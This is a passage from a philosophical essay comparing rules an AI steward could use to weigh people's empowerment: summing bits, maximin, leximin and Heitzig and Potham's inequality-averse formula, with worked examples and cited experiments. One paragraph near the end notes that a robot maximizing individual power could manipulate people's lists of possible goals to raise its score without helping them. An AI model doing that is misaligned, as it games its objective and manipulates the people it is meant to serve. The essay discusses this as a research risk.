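Yang and colleagues say that the problem itself doesn't determine what the weights should be. That is a difficulty for a personal assistant, since someone who pays for one may reasonably expect it to put them first. A steward has no single user, so equal weights are easier to defend. Their other worry is that the assistant had to know which actions the bystander could take. This is a bigger problem for a steward, which would need to know this about a whole population.

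### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If such a being exists, maximizing total utility requires sacrificing everyone else to it. The sum rule for empowerment has a similar problem, which can arise even when the one who gains is an ordinary person.

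Suppose a steward has 12 units of a resource to divide between Maya, who turns each unit into 2 bits of empowerment, and Tom, who turns each unit into 1. An equal split gives Maya 12 bits and Tom 6, for a total of 18. Giving everything to Maya produces 24 bits, which lets her choose among nearly 17 million outcomes but leaves Tom with no choice. A steward who maximizes the total will do this, because each unit given to Tom instead of Maya lowers the total by 1 bit.

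Maya might just be healthier, better educated or better connected. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen made this objection to utilitarianism. A utilitarian would give less income to a disabled person who gets half as much utility from it as someone else, although the disabled person seems to have a claim to more. A digital mind might make the problem worse by converting resources into empowerment more efficiently than any human.

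Wireless networks already do something close to maximizing total empowerment, and their data rates are also measured in bits. *Resource Allocation for Downlink Channel Transmission Based on Superposition Coding* (2013) reports that maximizing total throughput means transmitting only to the user with the best channel in each block of time. Signals fluctuate, so other users may get a turn, but *An Overview on Resource Allocation Techniques for Multi-User MIMO Systems* (2016) warns that users with poor channels can get little or no service.

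Defenders of the sum rule can reply that returns usually diminish. If options, rather than bits, grow in proportion to resources, each further bit takes twice as many resources as the last. Suppose Maya gets 2 options from each unit and Tom gets 1. If Maya receives m of the 12 units, their total is log₂(2m) + log₂(12 − m) bits, which is largest when m = 6. Maya's advantage adds 1 bit to the total however the steward divides the resource, so it is no reason to favour her. This reply is good wherever it applies, but it depends on adding bits. A steward that added options would still give Maya everything.

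The reply fails when power grows in direct proportion to money. Heitzig and Potham point out that this may happen if someone can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. For example, ten employees who each make one yes-or-no decision as instructed add 10 bits, and the next ten add another 10. The steward then maximizes the total by giving everything to whoever gains more bits per unit, however small the difference. If Maya gets 1.01 bits per unit and Tom gets 1, the steward gives Maya all 12 units, for a gain of 0.06 bits over an equal split.

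Another reply is that power has an upper limit. Heitzig and Potham note that a person's capability to attain a goal never exceeds 1, which avoids monsters with unlimited utility. The number of goals on the list therefore limits the person's total power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that channel capacity over T steps cannot exceed T × log₂ A, where A is the number of actions available at each step. With 4 actions and 5 steps, the limit is 10 bits. In the original example, Maya would reach this limit with 5 units, and the other 7 would go to Tom.

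But the limit rises with the time span and the number of actions. Over 1,000 steps it would be 2,000 bits, far more than 12 units could produce, so Maya would again get everything. People with more actions available also have higher limits, and they may well be the ones who convert units into bits efficiently. Even a low limit does little for Tom if there are enough people like Maya. Three of them would need 15 units to reach 10 bits each, more than the steward has. The steward could impose a lower limit, but it would then ignore real gains above that limit, and one reason for adding bits was to count every gain.

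## The case for putting the least empowered first

Tom ended up with no choice because the steward looked only at the total, and Maya was better at raising it. Maximin ranks outcomes only by how much power the least empowered person has, so no gain for Maya can make up for leaving Tom at zero. If the least empowered people in two outcomes have the same power, leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next least empowered, and so on upwards until they differ.

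To rank the three allocations from the first section, a steward using leximin would sort the bits in each from lowest to highest and compare them column by column:

| Allocation (bits) | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | First |
| (4, 3, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 | Second |
| (8, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 8 | Third |

The lowest figures all differ, so the steward can stop after the first column, and maximin gives the same ranking. The two rules can differ when the lowest figures match. For example, (2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 6) tie under maximin, but leximin ranks the second allocation higher because the third person has 6 bits instead of 2. Leximin would rank (2, 3, 3) above both because the middle person has 3 bits instead of 2, even though (2, 2, 6) has the larger total.

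Leximin also ranks outcomes the same way whether the steward measures power in bits or options, because whoever has the fewest bits also has the fewest options. The sum rule can rank outcomes differently depending on which of the two the steward adds. To use leximin, the steward has to know who has less power than whom, but not how much less.

### Justifying inequality to the person with least

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities are justified only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a rule known as the difference principle. Defenders of an unequal arrangement can then give the people at the bottom a reason to accept it, which is that the people at the bottom would have no more under any other arrangement. The person with 1 bit in (4, 3, 1) would have no such reason if (2, 2, 2) were possible. The same reasoning would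 favour (3, 5, 9) over (2, 2, 2), even though (3, 5, 9) is unequal.

In *Unjust inequalities*, the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs (2021) gives an example of how inequality can help everyone. A college that wants its rowing team to do well may feed the rowers better than other students, either before a race to give them strength or afterward to reward their effort. Similarly, a steward might give a surgeon more training and equipment than a patient if this most increases the patient's options.

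Rawls applied his principle to social and economic advantages such as income. Van Parijs applies maximin to "real freedom", the capacity to do whatever one might wish to do, as opposed to the mere right to do it. This is the closest the older literature comes to a rule for empowerment. Real freedom resembles individual power in particular, since both cover things a person might want as well as things they want now. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996), a review of his book *Real Freedom for All* (1995), lists his three conditions for a free society: it has a well-enforced structure of rights, each person owns themselves, and the person with the fewest opportunities has at least as many as the person with the fewest would have under any other arrangement. Van Parijs's book uses leximin to compare opportunities, as Vallentyne (1997) notes in *Self-ownership and equality*.

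Van Parijs argues for an unconditional income at the highest level a society can sustain, without trying to measure each person's freedom directly. A good part of the income would be provided in kind, as healthcare, education and public spaces. Because it does not depend on working, the income gives people bargaining power as well as purchasing power, since they can afford to turn down a bad job.

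Both philosophers also put some rights first. Rawls gave equal basic liberties priority over the difference principle, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, which applies his theory to AI, quotes both. Van Parijs starts from rights and self-ownership. Neither would let a government force Maya to spend her days helping Tom. A steward that only applied leximin to bits would have no such restriction, so it would follow only part of either theory.

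### Which rule people choose

Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagined people choosing a society without knowing their place in it, a condition he called the veil of ignorance. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, proposed choosing principles for AI in this way and suggested that people might want advanced AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five online studies in the UK, with 2,508 participants, 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting task with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really computer programs. Some fields had many trees and others few, and a larger harvest was supposed to earn a larger bonus. Participants told the assistant either to collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in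 the dense fields, or to help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs.

A chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) shows that almost three-quarters of participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. In the first study, the odds of making this choice were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as among participants who knew their field. In the next three studies, they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. In the fifth study, participants saw the same bar charts of likely harvests, but with the options labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil had no significant effect in that study, so the way the researchers described the principles seems to matter.

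Many participants also stood by their choice when it no longer benefited them. In the second study, Weidinger and colleagues asked people who had benefited when the assistant helped the disadvantaged what they would choose if they moved to a dense field. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66% kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest and then faced a move to a sparse field, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their choice.

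This is good evidence that people who don't know their position often prefer helping the worst off to maximizing a total. It is weaker evidence for maximin, because participants had only two principles to choose from. Also, the assistant could only add trees to someone's harvest, so helping one player never meant taking away what another already had.

Earlier experiments offered more alternatives. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report 98 experiments with groups of students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In most, the group had to agree on a principle for distributing income before its members learned their own shares, and the principle then determined what they were paid. The students could choose to maximize the lowest income, the average, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

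Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximize the lowest income, and ten chose to maximize the average without conditions. About 78% chose a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Seven other groups failed to agree, all in Poland, where the experimenters had stopped discussion after five minutes. In the recorded discussions, students worried about people going hungry but also about incentives to work. One student at first liked the idea of maximizing the lowest income, then asked, "Why would I want to work really hard and give them my money?"

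The two sets of results are compatible. People may prefer helping the worst off when the only alternative is a bare total, and still prefer a guaranteed minimum to maximin when they can have one. Weidinger and colleagues themselves recommend testing such mixed principles for AI. (A guaranteed minimum is a separate position from maximin, since it stops giving the worst off priority once they have enough.)

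Other experiments give a mixed picture:

- Bruner (2018), in *Decisions behind the veil*, found wide support for both utilitarianism and fair equality of opportunity, and participants gave utilitarianism priority.
- Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020), in *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, asked people to choose between hypothetical income distributions for seven or more individuals. They tended to choose the one with the higher bottom income but showed little concern for low incomes just above it, which fits maximin better than leximin.
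- Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents also favoured a high average with a guaranteed minimum, and agreed on it more uniformly than the students had. Their judgements varied with the underlying model and with the language of the agents' descriptions.

The last result suggests what a steward built on such models might favour by default. It is weak evidence about people, because the models may have learned about the original experiment in training. All of these studies concerned income or harvests, and nobody has shown that people would make the same choices about power over their own lives, where the worst outcome might be having no choice at all.

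### Whether maximin is too cautious

Suppose a steward is choosing between two arrangements for a thousand people. Under the first, 999 people have 8 bits each and one person has 1. Under the second, everyone has 1.1 bits. Someone behind the veil would have a 99.9% chance of getting 256 options under the first arrangement, but would be certain to get only about two under the second. Maximin still requires the second, because its worst-off person has 1.1 bits rather than 1.

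Harsanyi thought no sensible person would choose this way. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, he pointed out that someone who always guarded against the worst possible outcome could never cross a street. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's conclusion to pessimism and a dislike of risk and unknown probabilities.

Rawls replied that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning probabilities to positions, and that they are choosing for life, so they could not recover from a bad result as a gambler might. The argument about probabilities is unconvincing here because the steward can count how many people occupy each position. The argument about permanence is stronger, at least if nobody can later replace the steward or its rule.

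A better defence treats maximin as a way to justify a choice to the person at the bottom, rather than as a strategy for gambling. The steward owes that person a justification, and it is a poor one to say that there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being them. Some evidence suggests that people do think in these terms. In the first study by Weidinger and colleagues, whether participants mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2025), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, gave people matching choices about their own investments and about the distribution of wealth in a group. People's preferences about equality were independent of those about risk. So concern for the worst off is probably more than caution, although this doesn't show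 that the concern should be absolute.

The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, argued that Rawls's reasoning supports only insurance against disaster. People insure their houses because losing a home would be a calamity, but they don't keep paying larger premiums for ever smaller improvements in the payout. If the worst-off person already has a good life, the insurance reasoning allows a small loss to that person in exchange for a large gain to others, which maximin forbids. Hare seems to me to read the insurance argument correctly, though someone who thinks a policy must be justifiable to the worst off can reject the comparison with insurance.

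### How many people may lose

The same example looks worse from the position of the 999, who each fall from 256 options to about two so that one person can gain a tenth of a bit. Maximin would give the same answer if 999 million people stood to lose, because the number of people who lose doesn't affect it. That number does affect Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total, though the total comes closer to maximin as ξ rises.

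Rawls expected such cases to be rare, because in a well-run economy the prospects of different groups tend to rise and fall together. A policy that ruined 999 people would usually harm the poorest person too. His argument is plausible for taxes and schools, which affect whole groups at once. It is weaker for a steward that can redirect resources person by person, since the steward might find many trades that no legislature could make.

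A defender of maximin can also accept the result. Under the second arrangement, nobody is as badly off as one person would have been under the first. If people's complaints should be compared one at a time, the person with 1 bit has the strongest complaint, however many others would lose. But this requires believing that many serious losses can never outweigh one small gain, which is hard to accept when the gain is a tenth of a bit.

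### The bottomless demand

Maximin avoids Nozick's utility monster but has nearly the opposite problem. Suppose Maya again gets 2 bits from each of 12 units of a resource, while Tom has a severe disability and gets only 0.01 bits from each. Maximin moves units to Tom until the two have equal power. Tom then has about 11.94 units and Maya 0.06, and each has about 0.12 bits. An equal split would have given Maya 12 bits and Tom only about 0.06 bits less than he gets under maximin.

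Leximin gives the same result, and it also behaves strangely as Tom's condition changes. If extra resources couldn't help Tom, he would have 0 bits under every division, so the divisions would tie on his empowerment and leximin would give Maya all 12 units. But if a new treatment let Tom gain even 0.01 bits per unit, Maya's share would fall from 12 units to almost none.

Rawls mostly set this problem aside by assuming that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. A steward could avoid it by equalizing resources instead of power, which would give Maya and Tom 6 units each. But that would ignore Tom's disability, and Sen criticized other theories for the same kind of omission.

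As a compromise, Van Parijs proposes in *Real Freedom for All* that society compensate Tom until at least one person would prefer Tom's whole package of abilities and resources to Maya's. This limits what Tom can claim, but the limit depends on other people's tastes, so one person with unusual preferences could end his compensation early. The proposal also departs from leximin applied to bits, since Tom may still have far less power than Maya when the compensation stops.

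### Which versions recommend levelling down

Suppose that Maya has 2 bits and Tom has 1, and the steward could reduce Maya to 1 bit without helping Tom. Philosophers call this levelling down. It makes the two more equal, but it harms one of them and benefits nobody, so critics of equality often use it as an objection. Whether the objection applies to maximin depends on how one states the rule. Van Parijs distinguishes three readings, and the table adds leximin:

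| Version of the rule | Preferred outcome | Levelling down |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is just only if it helps the worse off | (1, 1) | Required |
| Only the position of the worse off matters | Neither | Permitted |
| Inequality is unjust only if it harms the worse off | (2, 1) | Ruled out |
| Leximin | (2, 1) | Ruled out |

The objection applies fully only to the first version. Rawls's earliest wording, from 1958, suggests this version, because it treats inequalities as arbitrary unless they can be expected to benefit everyone. Plain maximin does not recommend levelling down, but it gives the steward no reason to avoid it, which is a serious defect in a system that might have other reasons for reducing Maya's power. Leximin always counts against levelling down, because Maya's loss is the first difference in its comparison.

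Van Parijs adds that the choice between (1, 1) and (2, 1) is artificial. If both are possible, something like (1.9, 1.1) probably is too, and every version ranks it highest. In an essay for Gulbenkian Ideas (2021), he therefore puts more emphasis on "lifting the bottom" than on reducing the top. This works well for money, which a government can transfer, but less well for some kinds of power. For example, a steward could stop Maya from using her musical training but could not transfer it to Tom.

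Leximin recommends (2, 2, 2) over (4, 3, 1). The third person gains one bit, and the other two lose three bits between them. This is not levelling down, because the third person gains, but leximin's defenders have to justify it as a trade-off.

### How one wrong figure can steer the steward

A rule that depends on the lowest figure can give the wrong result if that figure is wrong. Suppose Ann has 3 bits, Ben has 4 and Maya has 5, and a proposed programme would raise Maya's figure by half a bit but lower Ann's and Ben's by 1 bit each. With accurate figures, the minimum would fall from 3 to 2, so a steward following maximin would reject the programme. But if the steward's records wrongly gave Maya 1 bit, the recorded minimum would rise from 1 to 1.5, and the steward would approve it.

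Accurate figures for Ann and Ben cannot correct the mistake, because both would still appear to have more than Maya. The programme fails under the sum rule either way, since the total falls by 1.5 bits whatever Maya started with. But Maya could distort that total by exaggerating how much she would gain.

Maya might cause the error deliberately, for instance by hiding her savings or pretending she can't use a computer. The error might also come from the steward's own model of behaviour, because if the steward underestimated her competence, it would underestimate her individual power.

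Even honest random errors can mislead the steward in a large population. Suppose everyone really has 5 bits and the steward's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a bit. The lowest estimate would typically be about 3.4 bits among a thousand people and about 2.6 among a million. The steward would then devote itself to someone who is no worse off than anyone else, and that person's apparent need would be greater in a larger population.

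Heitzig and Potham warn that inaccurate models of the world or human behaviour could lead to wishful thinking. They recommend that an AI system favour actions with higher scores without always taking the highest, partly because some actions will only seem empowering. But the scores would still depend on a mistaken estimate of how empowered the least empowered are.

A more direct remedy is to look at groups, as Rawls and Van Parijs usually do. If the steward maximized the average power of the lowest tenth of a thousand people, one false figure would count for only a hundredth of the result. But the steward could then let the least empowered person in that group fall to zero whenever the other 99 gained more in total than that person lost.

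## The case for an inequality-averse total with limited trade-offs

Averaging the lowest tenth makes a steward less sensitive to one false figure, but it ignores the other nine tenths of the population. Heitzig and Potham count everyone, and give each further bit less weight the more bits its holder already has. Their formula for a population's aggregate power at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

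where I is a person's individual power in bits, the sum runs over all the people, and ξ is the inequality-aversion parameter, which must be greater than 0.

Each term of the sum is a penalty for one person's lack of power. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 divided by the number of options: 1 for someone with no choice, 1/2 for someone with two options, and 1/256 for someone with 256. Because of the minus sign, a smaller total penalty gives a higher score. In (4, 3, 1), for example, the penalties are 1/16, 1/8 and 1/2. They add up to about 0.69, so P is 0.54.

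A penalty can shrink towards zero but never go below it, which limits how much the steward can raise the score by helping any one person. The formula also gives more weight to people who have less. A small gain for someone who has d fewer bits than another person counts 2^(ξd) times as much as the same gain for the other person, so with ξ = 1, a gain for someone 3 bits behind counts 8 times as much.

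P is measured in bits, but it isn't the power of any person or group. When the penalties add up to more than 1, P is negative, and Heitzig and Potham interpret it as an amount of disempowerment.

The rule first appeared in 2025, when Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 and took the formula from a family that economists often use to express aversion to inequality. The August 2026 paper leaves ξ open and derives the formula from axioms. The 2025 version also has an extra exponent, but this matters only for comparing different times, so for the same ξ the two versions rank present outcomes identically.

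### Where the formula comes from

The argument relies mainly on six of the axioms. Five have already come up: anonymity, independence, delay invariance (making everyone's goals equally harder to attain doesn't change the ranking), inequality aversion (moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the score) and limited trade-off (some losses to one person outweigh any gain to an equally powerful person). The sixth, disempowerment focus, requires that adding a person with unlimited power not change the score.

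As with the sum rule, Debreu's theorem and delay invariance limit the steward to adding bits, adding options raised to a positive power, or adding penalties and trying to keep their total low.

Delay invariance is a strong requirement. If every goal becomes half as likely for everyone and ζ = 2, each person's individual power falls by 2 bits, however much they had. The ranking must therefore stay the same whenever everyone loses the same number of bits.

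Heitzig and Potham use either inequality aversion or limited trade-offs to choose the penalties. Moving a bit from a stronger person to a weaker one leaves total bits unchanged and usually lowers total options, so neither sum is inequality-averse. Neither sum limits trade-offs either.

Disempowerment focus alone would be enough to select the penalties, although Heitzig and Potham don't point this out. Under either of the two sums, a person with unlimited power would add an unlimited amount and outweigh everyone else. Under the third, that person's penalty is zero, so the score stays the same. Someone who rejects both inequality aversion and limited trade-off but accepts the other axioms still arrives at the same formula. A defender of the sum rule must also reject disempowerment focus, and could reasonably do so, because on that view a very powerful person adds a great deal to the total.

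The logarithm in front of the sum comes from one more axiom, which requires that power over unrelated parts of life add up when there is only one person. In that case, P is ξ × I. The logarithm never changes which of two present outcomes ranks higher.

The derivation also assumes that only individuals' power counts. An electorate can decide an election even though hardly any single voter can, and P doesn't include that collective power. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could measure the power of groups as well and base P on it, but they don't develop the idea.

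### From the sum rule to maximin

For a fixed population, ξ moves the rule between the two earlier positions. When ξ is very small, each penalty is close to 1 − 0.69ξI, so the total penalty falls in proportion to the total number of bits, and the steward ranks outcomes almost as the sum rule would. When ξ is very large, the least empowered person's penalty is so much bigger than all the others that it determines the ranking. If the least empowered people in two outcomes have equal power, their penalties cancel out and the ranking depends on the next least empowered person, so a large enough ξ gives the same answer as leximin.

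The table compares different values of ξ using the three allocations from the first section. For each allocation, it shows the equal level, which is the number of bits that would give the same score as the allocation if everyone had that amount, calculated from the published formula.

| ξ | (4, 3, 1) | (8, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 2.00 | (8, 1, 0) |
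| 0.05 | 2.64 | 2.79 | 2.00 | (8, 1, 0) |
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 1.52 | 2.00 | (4, 3, 1) |
| 1 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 2.00 | (4, 3, 1) |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.63 | 2.00 | (2, 2, 2) |
| 33 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 2.00 | (2, 2, 2) |

The equal level is the average number of bits in the top row and close to the lowest number in the bottom row. The preferred allocation changes from (8, 1, 0) to (4, 3, 1) when ξ reaches about 0.09, and to (2, 2, 2) at about 1.27. So a fairly small aversion is enough to reject the allocation that leaves someone with no choice, while preferring complete equality takes about fourteen times as much.

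The rule also avoids the choice that made maximin look too cautious, which was to let 999 people fall from 8 bits to 1.1 so that one person could rise from 1 bit to 1.1. With ξ = 1, the total penalty is about 4.4 if the steward changes nothing and about 467 if it brings everyone to 1.1 bits, so it changes nothing. The steward would choose the same option as under maximin only if ξ were above roughly 100.

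A moderate ξ also makes the steward less vulnerable to a single wrong figure. In the earlier example, the records wrongly gave Maya 1 bit, so a steward following maximin approved a programme that took 1 bit each from Ann and Ben. With ξ = 1, the steward would reject the programme despite the error, because Ann's and Ben's losses still count. With ξ = 2, it would wrongly approve the programme, as it did under maximin.

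All of this holds only for a population of fixed size. Every additional person adds a penalty, however powerful they are, so P treats births quite differently from the sum rule and maximin.

### How far the rule protects a last choice

Heitzig and Potham's main reason for limiting trade-offs is to protect a person's last choice. Suppose Tom has 1 bit, a choice between two options, and the steward could take it away to benefit k other people who also have 1 bit each. Tom's penalty would rise from 2^(−ξ) to 1. However much the others gained, they could at most eliminate their own penalties, which add up to k × 2^(−ξ). The gains can never make up for Tom's loss if

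k × 2^(−ξ) ≤ 1 − 2^(−ξ), which means k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, this protects Tom against one other person. If Ann has two options, no increase in her power could justify taking Tom's last choice, even if she ended up with a million options. But if Ann and Ben would each go from two options to five, their penalties would fall by 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total. Tom's would rise by 0.5, so the steward would take his last choice.

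Protecting Tom against larger groups requires a larger ξ. A value of 10 covers 1,023 others, and a value of 20 covers about a million. Protecting him against 8 billion people with 1 bit each requires a value of about 33.

The protection is much stronger when the others already have a lot of power, because more power can reduce their penalties only slightly. If each of them has b bits, no gains to up to 2^(ξb) − 2^(ξ(b−1)) of them, or 2^(b−1) when ξ = 1, can outweigh the loss of Tom's last choice. This extends the published corollary, and the table gives some results.

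| Bits each of the others already has | Others Tom is protected against at ξ = 1 | ξ needed to protect Tom against 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 128 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 2.1 |
| 34 | 8.6 billion | 1.0 |

A person in a wealthy society can probably attain very many goals, so even a modest ξ would stop the steward from sacrificing someone's last choice for the comfortable majority. The steward might still sacrifice Tom's choices, but mainly for other people with very little power. That trade-off is more defensible because their claims are much like his, but Tom's protection would then depend on how many of them there are.

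It also depends on how many decisions the steward makes. Suppose that Tom, Ann and Ben each have 1 bit and ξ = 1. The steward could first take half of Tom's bit to raise Ann to 2 bits, and later take the other half to raise Ben to 3 bits. Each step improves the score, although neither Ann's gain nor Ben's alone would justify taking Tom's whole bit. Over years, a steward will find many more people who could benefit from small reductions in Tom's power than it would in any one decision.

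According to a seminar announcement for Heitzig and Potham's 2025 work, an agent that fully maximized their metric would be "guaranteed", relative to its model of the world, not to disempower humanity. This guarantee applies to the aggregate, P. When Ann and Ben go from two options to five and Tom loses his last choice, P rises from −0.58 to −0.49, so the formula counts the change as a gain in humanity's power.

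### Dividing a resource

According to Heitzig and Potham, a steward following this rule will split a resource equally between two people who would use it equally well, unless power rises very steeply with resources. For example, if 12 units each provide 1 bit, an equal split with ξ = 1 leaves each person with a penalty of 1/64, while giving everything to one person leaves the other with a penalty of 1. Maximin would also split the units equally, but the sum rule would rank the two splits equally because both total 12 bits.

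The 2025 supplement by Heitzig and Potham looks more closely at people who pay others to make choices on their behalf. In its model, the world has many yes-or-no features, and a separate agent controls each one. An agent flips a coin unless somebody pays it one unit to make a particular choice. A person's goals may specify any number of features, so people with more money can reliably attain more specific goals. Power then doesn't follow a simple curve, but the steward still splits an even number of units equally. This result holds whether the calculation gives more specific goals less weight or much more weight.

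The exception arises when additional resources become more valuable the more someone already has. Suppose a person's power in bits is the square of the number of units they hold, and the steward has one unit to divide between two people. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, for a total penalty of 1.68. Giving the whole unit to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with 0, for a total penalty of 1.5, so the steward concentrates the resource. In an intermediate case from Heitzig and Potham, power falls steeply as someone's share approaches zero, and the steward gives about 14% to one person and the rest to the other.

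In the example, the exception depends on the resource being scarce. With two units and the same curve, an equal split gives each person 1 bit, for a penalty of 1. Giving both units to one person leaves that person with 4 bits and the other with 0, for a penalty of 1.06. The steward therefore splits the units equally, although the sum rule would still give both to one person.

These results all assume that the two people turn resources into power in the same way, but Maya and Tom don't. In the earlier example, each of the 12 units gives 2 bits to Maya or 1 bit to Tom. Minimizing the total penalty gives Maya 4 + 1/(3ξ) units, unless that is more than the steward has.

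| Rule | Maya's units | Tom's units | Maya's bits | Tom's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| ξ = 0.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| ξ = 1 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Maximin | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The steward leaves Tom with nothing only if ξ is about 0.04 or less. With ξ = 1, Tom gets nearly as much as under maximin, and Maya keeps a small advantage because she uses resources better.

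The rule differs more from maximin when Tom has a severe disability and gets only 0.01 bits from each unit. Maximin would take almost everything from Maya and leave both of them with about 0.12 bits. With ξ = 1, Maya gets about 3.9 units and has 7.7 bits, while Tom gets the other 8.1 units and has 0.08 bits. Two-thirds of the resource still goes towards a very small benefit for Tom, but his claim has a limit. With ξ = 33, the value that would protect Tom's last choice against 8 billion others, Maya would have only 0.35 bits. The rule would then be almost as demanding as maximin, whose unlimited demands make it hard to accept.

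### What researchers have tested

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in which Heitzig and Potham put a robot and one simulated person in a small gridworld where a locked door kept the person from reaching part of the grid. The person's goal was a square on the other side. The robot had no information about this goal and treated every open square as a possible one. It received no reward for helping the person reach the right square, and learned only from how much its actions changed the person's power, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1.

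The researchers trained the robot five times from different random seeds. Every time, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can work out a useful sequence of steps without knowing what the person wants. The experiment included only one person, so it provides no evidence about how the robot would weigh people against each other. With a single person, every value of ξ gives the same ranking of present situations.

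The August 2026 paper contains no experiments. Its four propositions about how a robot would behave, which cover menus, confirmation, commitments and being paused, each concern one person. Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating the measures at a larger scale and testing the approach, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In their November paper, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, also assume one robot and one person, and describe their results as a base case for work on several people. Yang and colleagues' bystander experiments involved two people, but their combined objective simply added the two people's empowerment.

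Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot maximizing individual power could manipulate the list of possible goals, a problem they study in a separate manuscript. With several people, the robot would raise its score most by manipulating the goals of those with the least power. If it could split each of Tom's attainable goals into two, it would credit him with another bit and halve his penalty (at ξ = 1) without helping him. Doing the same for Maya would barely change the score, because her penalty is already close to zero.

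### Whether the aversion is too strong

The formula protects every bit in the same way, although Heitzig and Potham present their corollary as protection for a person's last bit. This follows from delay invariance, which requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone moves up or down by the same number of bits. With ξ = 1, if Ann and Tom both start with two options, no gain to Ann can make up for Tom falling to one. The same is true if both start with 256 options and Tom falls to 128. The first restriction seems reasonable, but the second is much harder to defend because Tom would still have plenty of choice.

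The rule seems mild when the stakes are small. Heitzig and Potham calculate that with ξ = 1, taking one option from someone who has many can be offset by giving two more to an equally powerful person, or five more to someone with twice as many. The price then rises quickly. If Tom and Ann both have 256 options, Ann would have to gain about 20 to make up for Tom losing 17, 128 to make up for 64, and 1,920 to make up for 120. If Tom loses 128, no gain is large enough. (These figures are calculated from the formula.)

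This is an example of a general problem. *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2021) shows that, under several leading theories, a seemingly reasonable aversion to small inequalities implies an extreme aversion to large ones. Such a theory may have to reject a change that gives half the population an arbitrarily large benefit at some loss to the other half. At ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham's rule rejects any such change if everyone starts with equal power and each person in the other half would lose 1 bit.

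A defender could reply that Nebel and Stefánsson's dilemmas are more troubling for wellbeing than for power. Going from 256 options to a million may hardly improve Ann's life, so refusing her that gain to spare Tom a loss is less strange than refusing an unlimited amount of happiness. This is a fair point about Ann's gain, but it also applies to Tom's loss. If options beyond the first few hundred matter little, Tom has little reason to complain about having 128 instead of 256.

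Another response is to choose a smaller ξ. The smallest loss that no gain to one equally powerful person can offset is 1/ξ bits. With ξ = 0.1 that is 10 bits, so the steward would no longer refuse to halve Tom's 256 options. But it would also take away his last choice if Ann, starting with two options, gained enough. Protecting the last choice strictly and the others less strictly would require giving up delay invariance, and with it the argument for this formula.

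A larger ξ makes the problem at the top worse. Suppose 8 billion people have 8 bits each and one person has 1 bit. With ξ = 33, the steward would reduce everyone else from 256 options to 4 if this gave that one person 4 options instead of 2. A ξ large enough to protect one person's last choice from the claims of everyone else therefore also requires everyone else to make very large sacrifices for one person's second bit.

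Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially in how much inequality aversion they require. They chose strong aversion because their main worry is that AI will disempower people. They also think that the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura's idea of minimal individual rights can justify it. On this idea, each person should have at least some choices that are theirs to make, even if others would benefit from overriding them.

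That is a good argument for protecting Tom's last choice, but it only partly supports the formula. A right to some minimum of choice would not normally disappear because a second person stood to gain, as Tom's protection does when ξ = 1. It also would not entitle Tom to keep all 256 of his options. Minimal rights treat one level of power differently from the levels above it, which P does not do.

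## The case for floors and rights instead of a total

Heitzig and Potham's total protects Tom's last choice only as long as few enough other people stand to gain from taking it. Defenders of floors and rights think no total should decide who loses power. On their view, a steward must first check whether an action is allowed at all, and the number of people who would benefit has no place in that check. They differ about what the steward should look for:

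| Position | What the steward must check for every person |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed threshold | Does this person have enough power in each important area of life? |
| Rights as constraints | Would the action do something to this person that nobody may do to them? |
| No one worse off | Does this person have at least as much power as under the baseline? |
| Capability ceilings | Would this person's options push somebody else below a threshold? |

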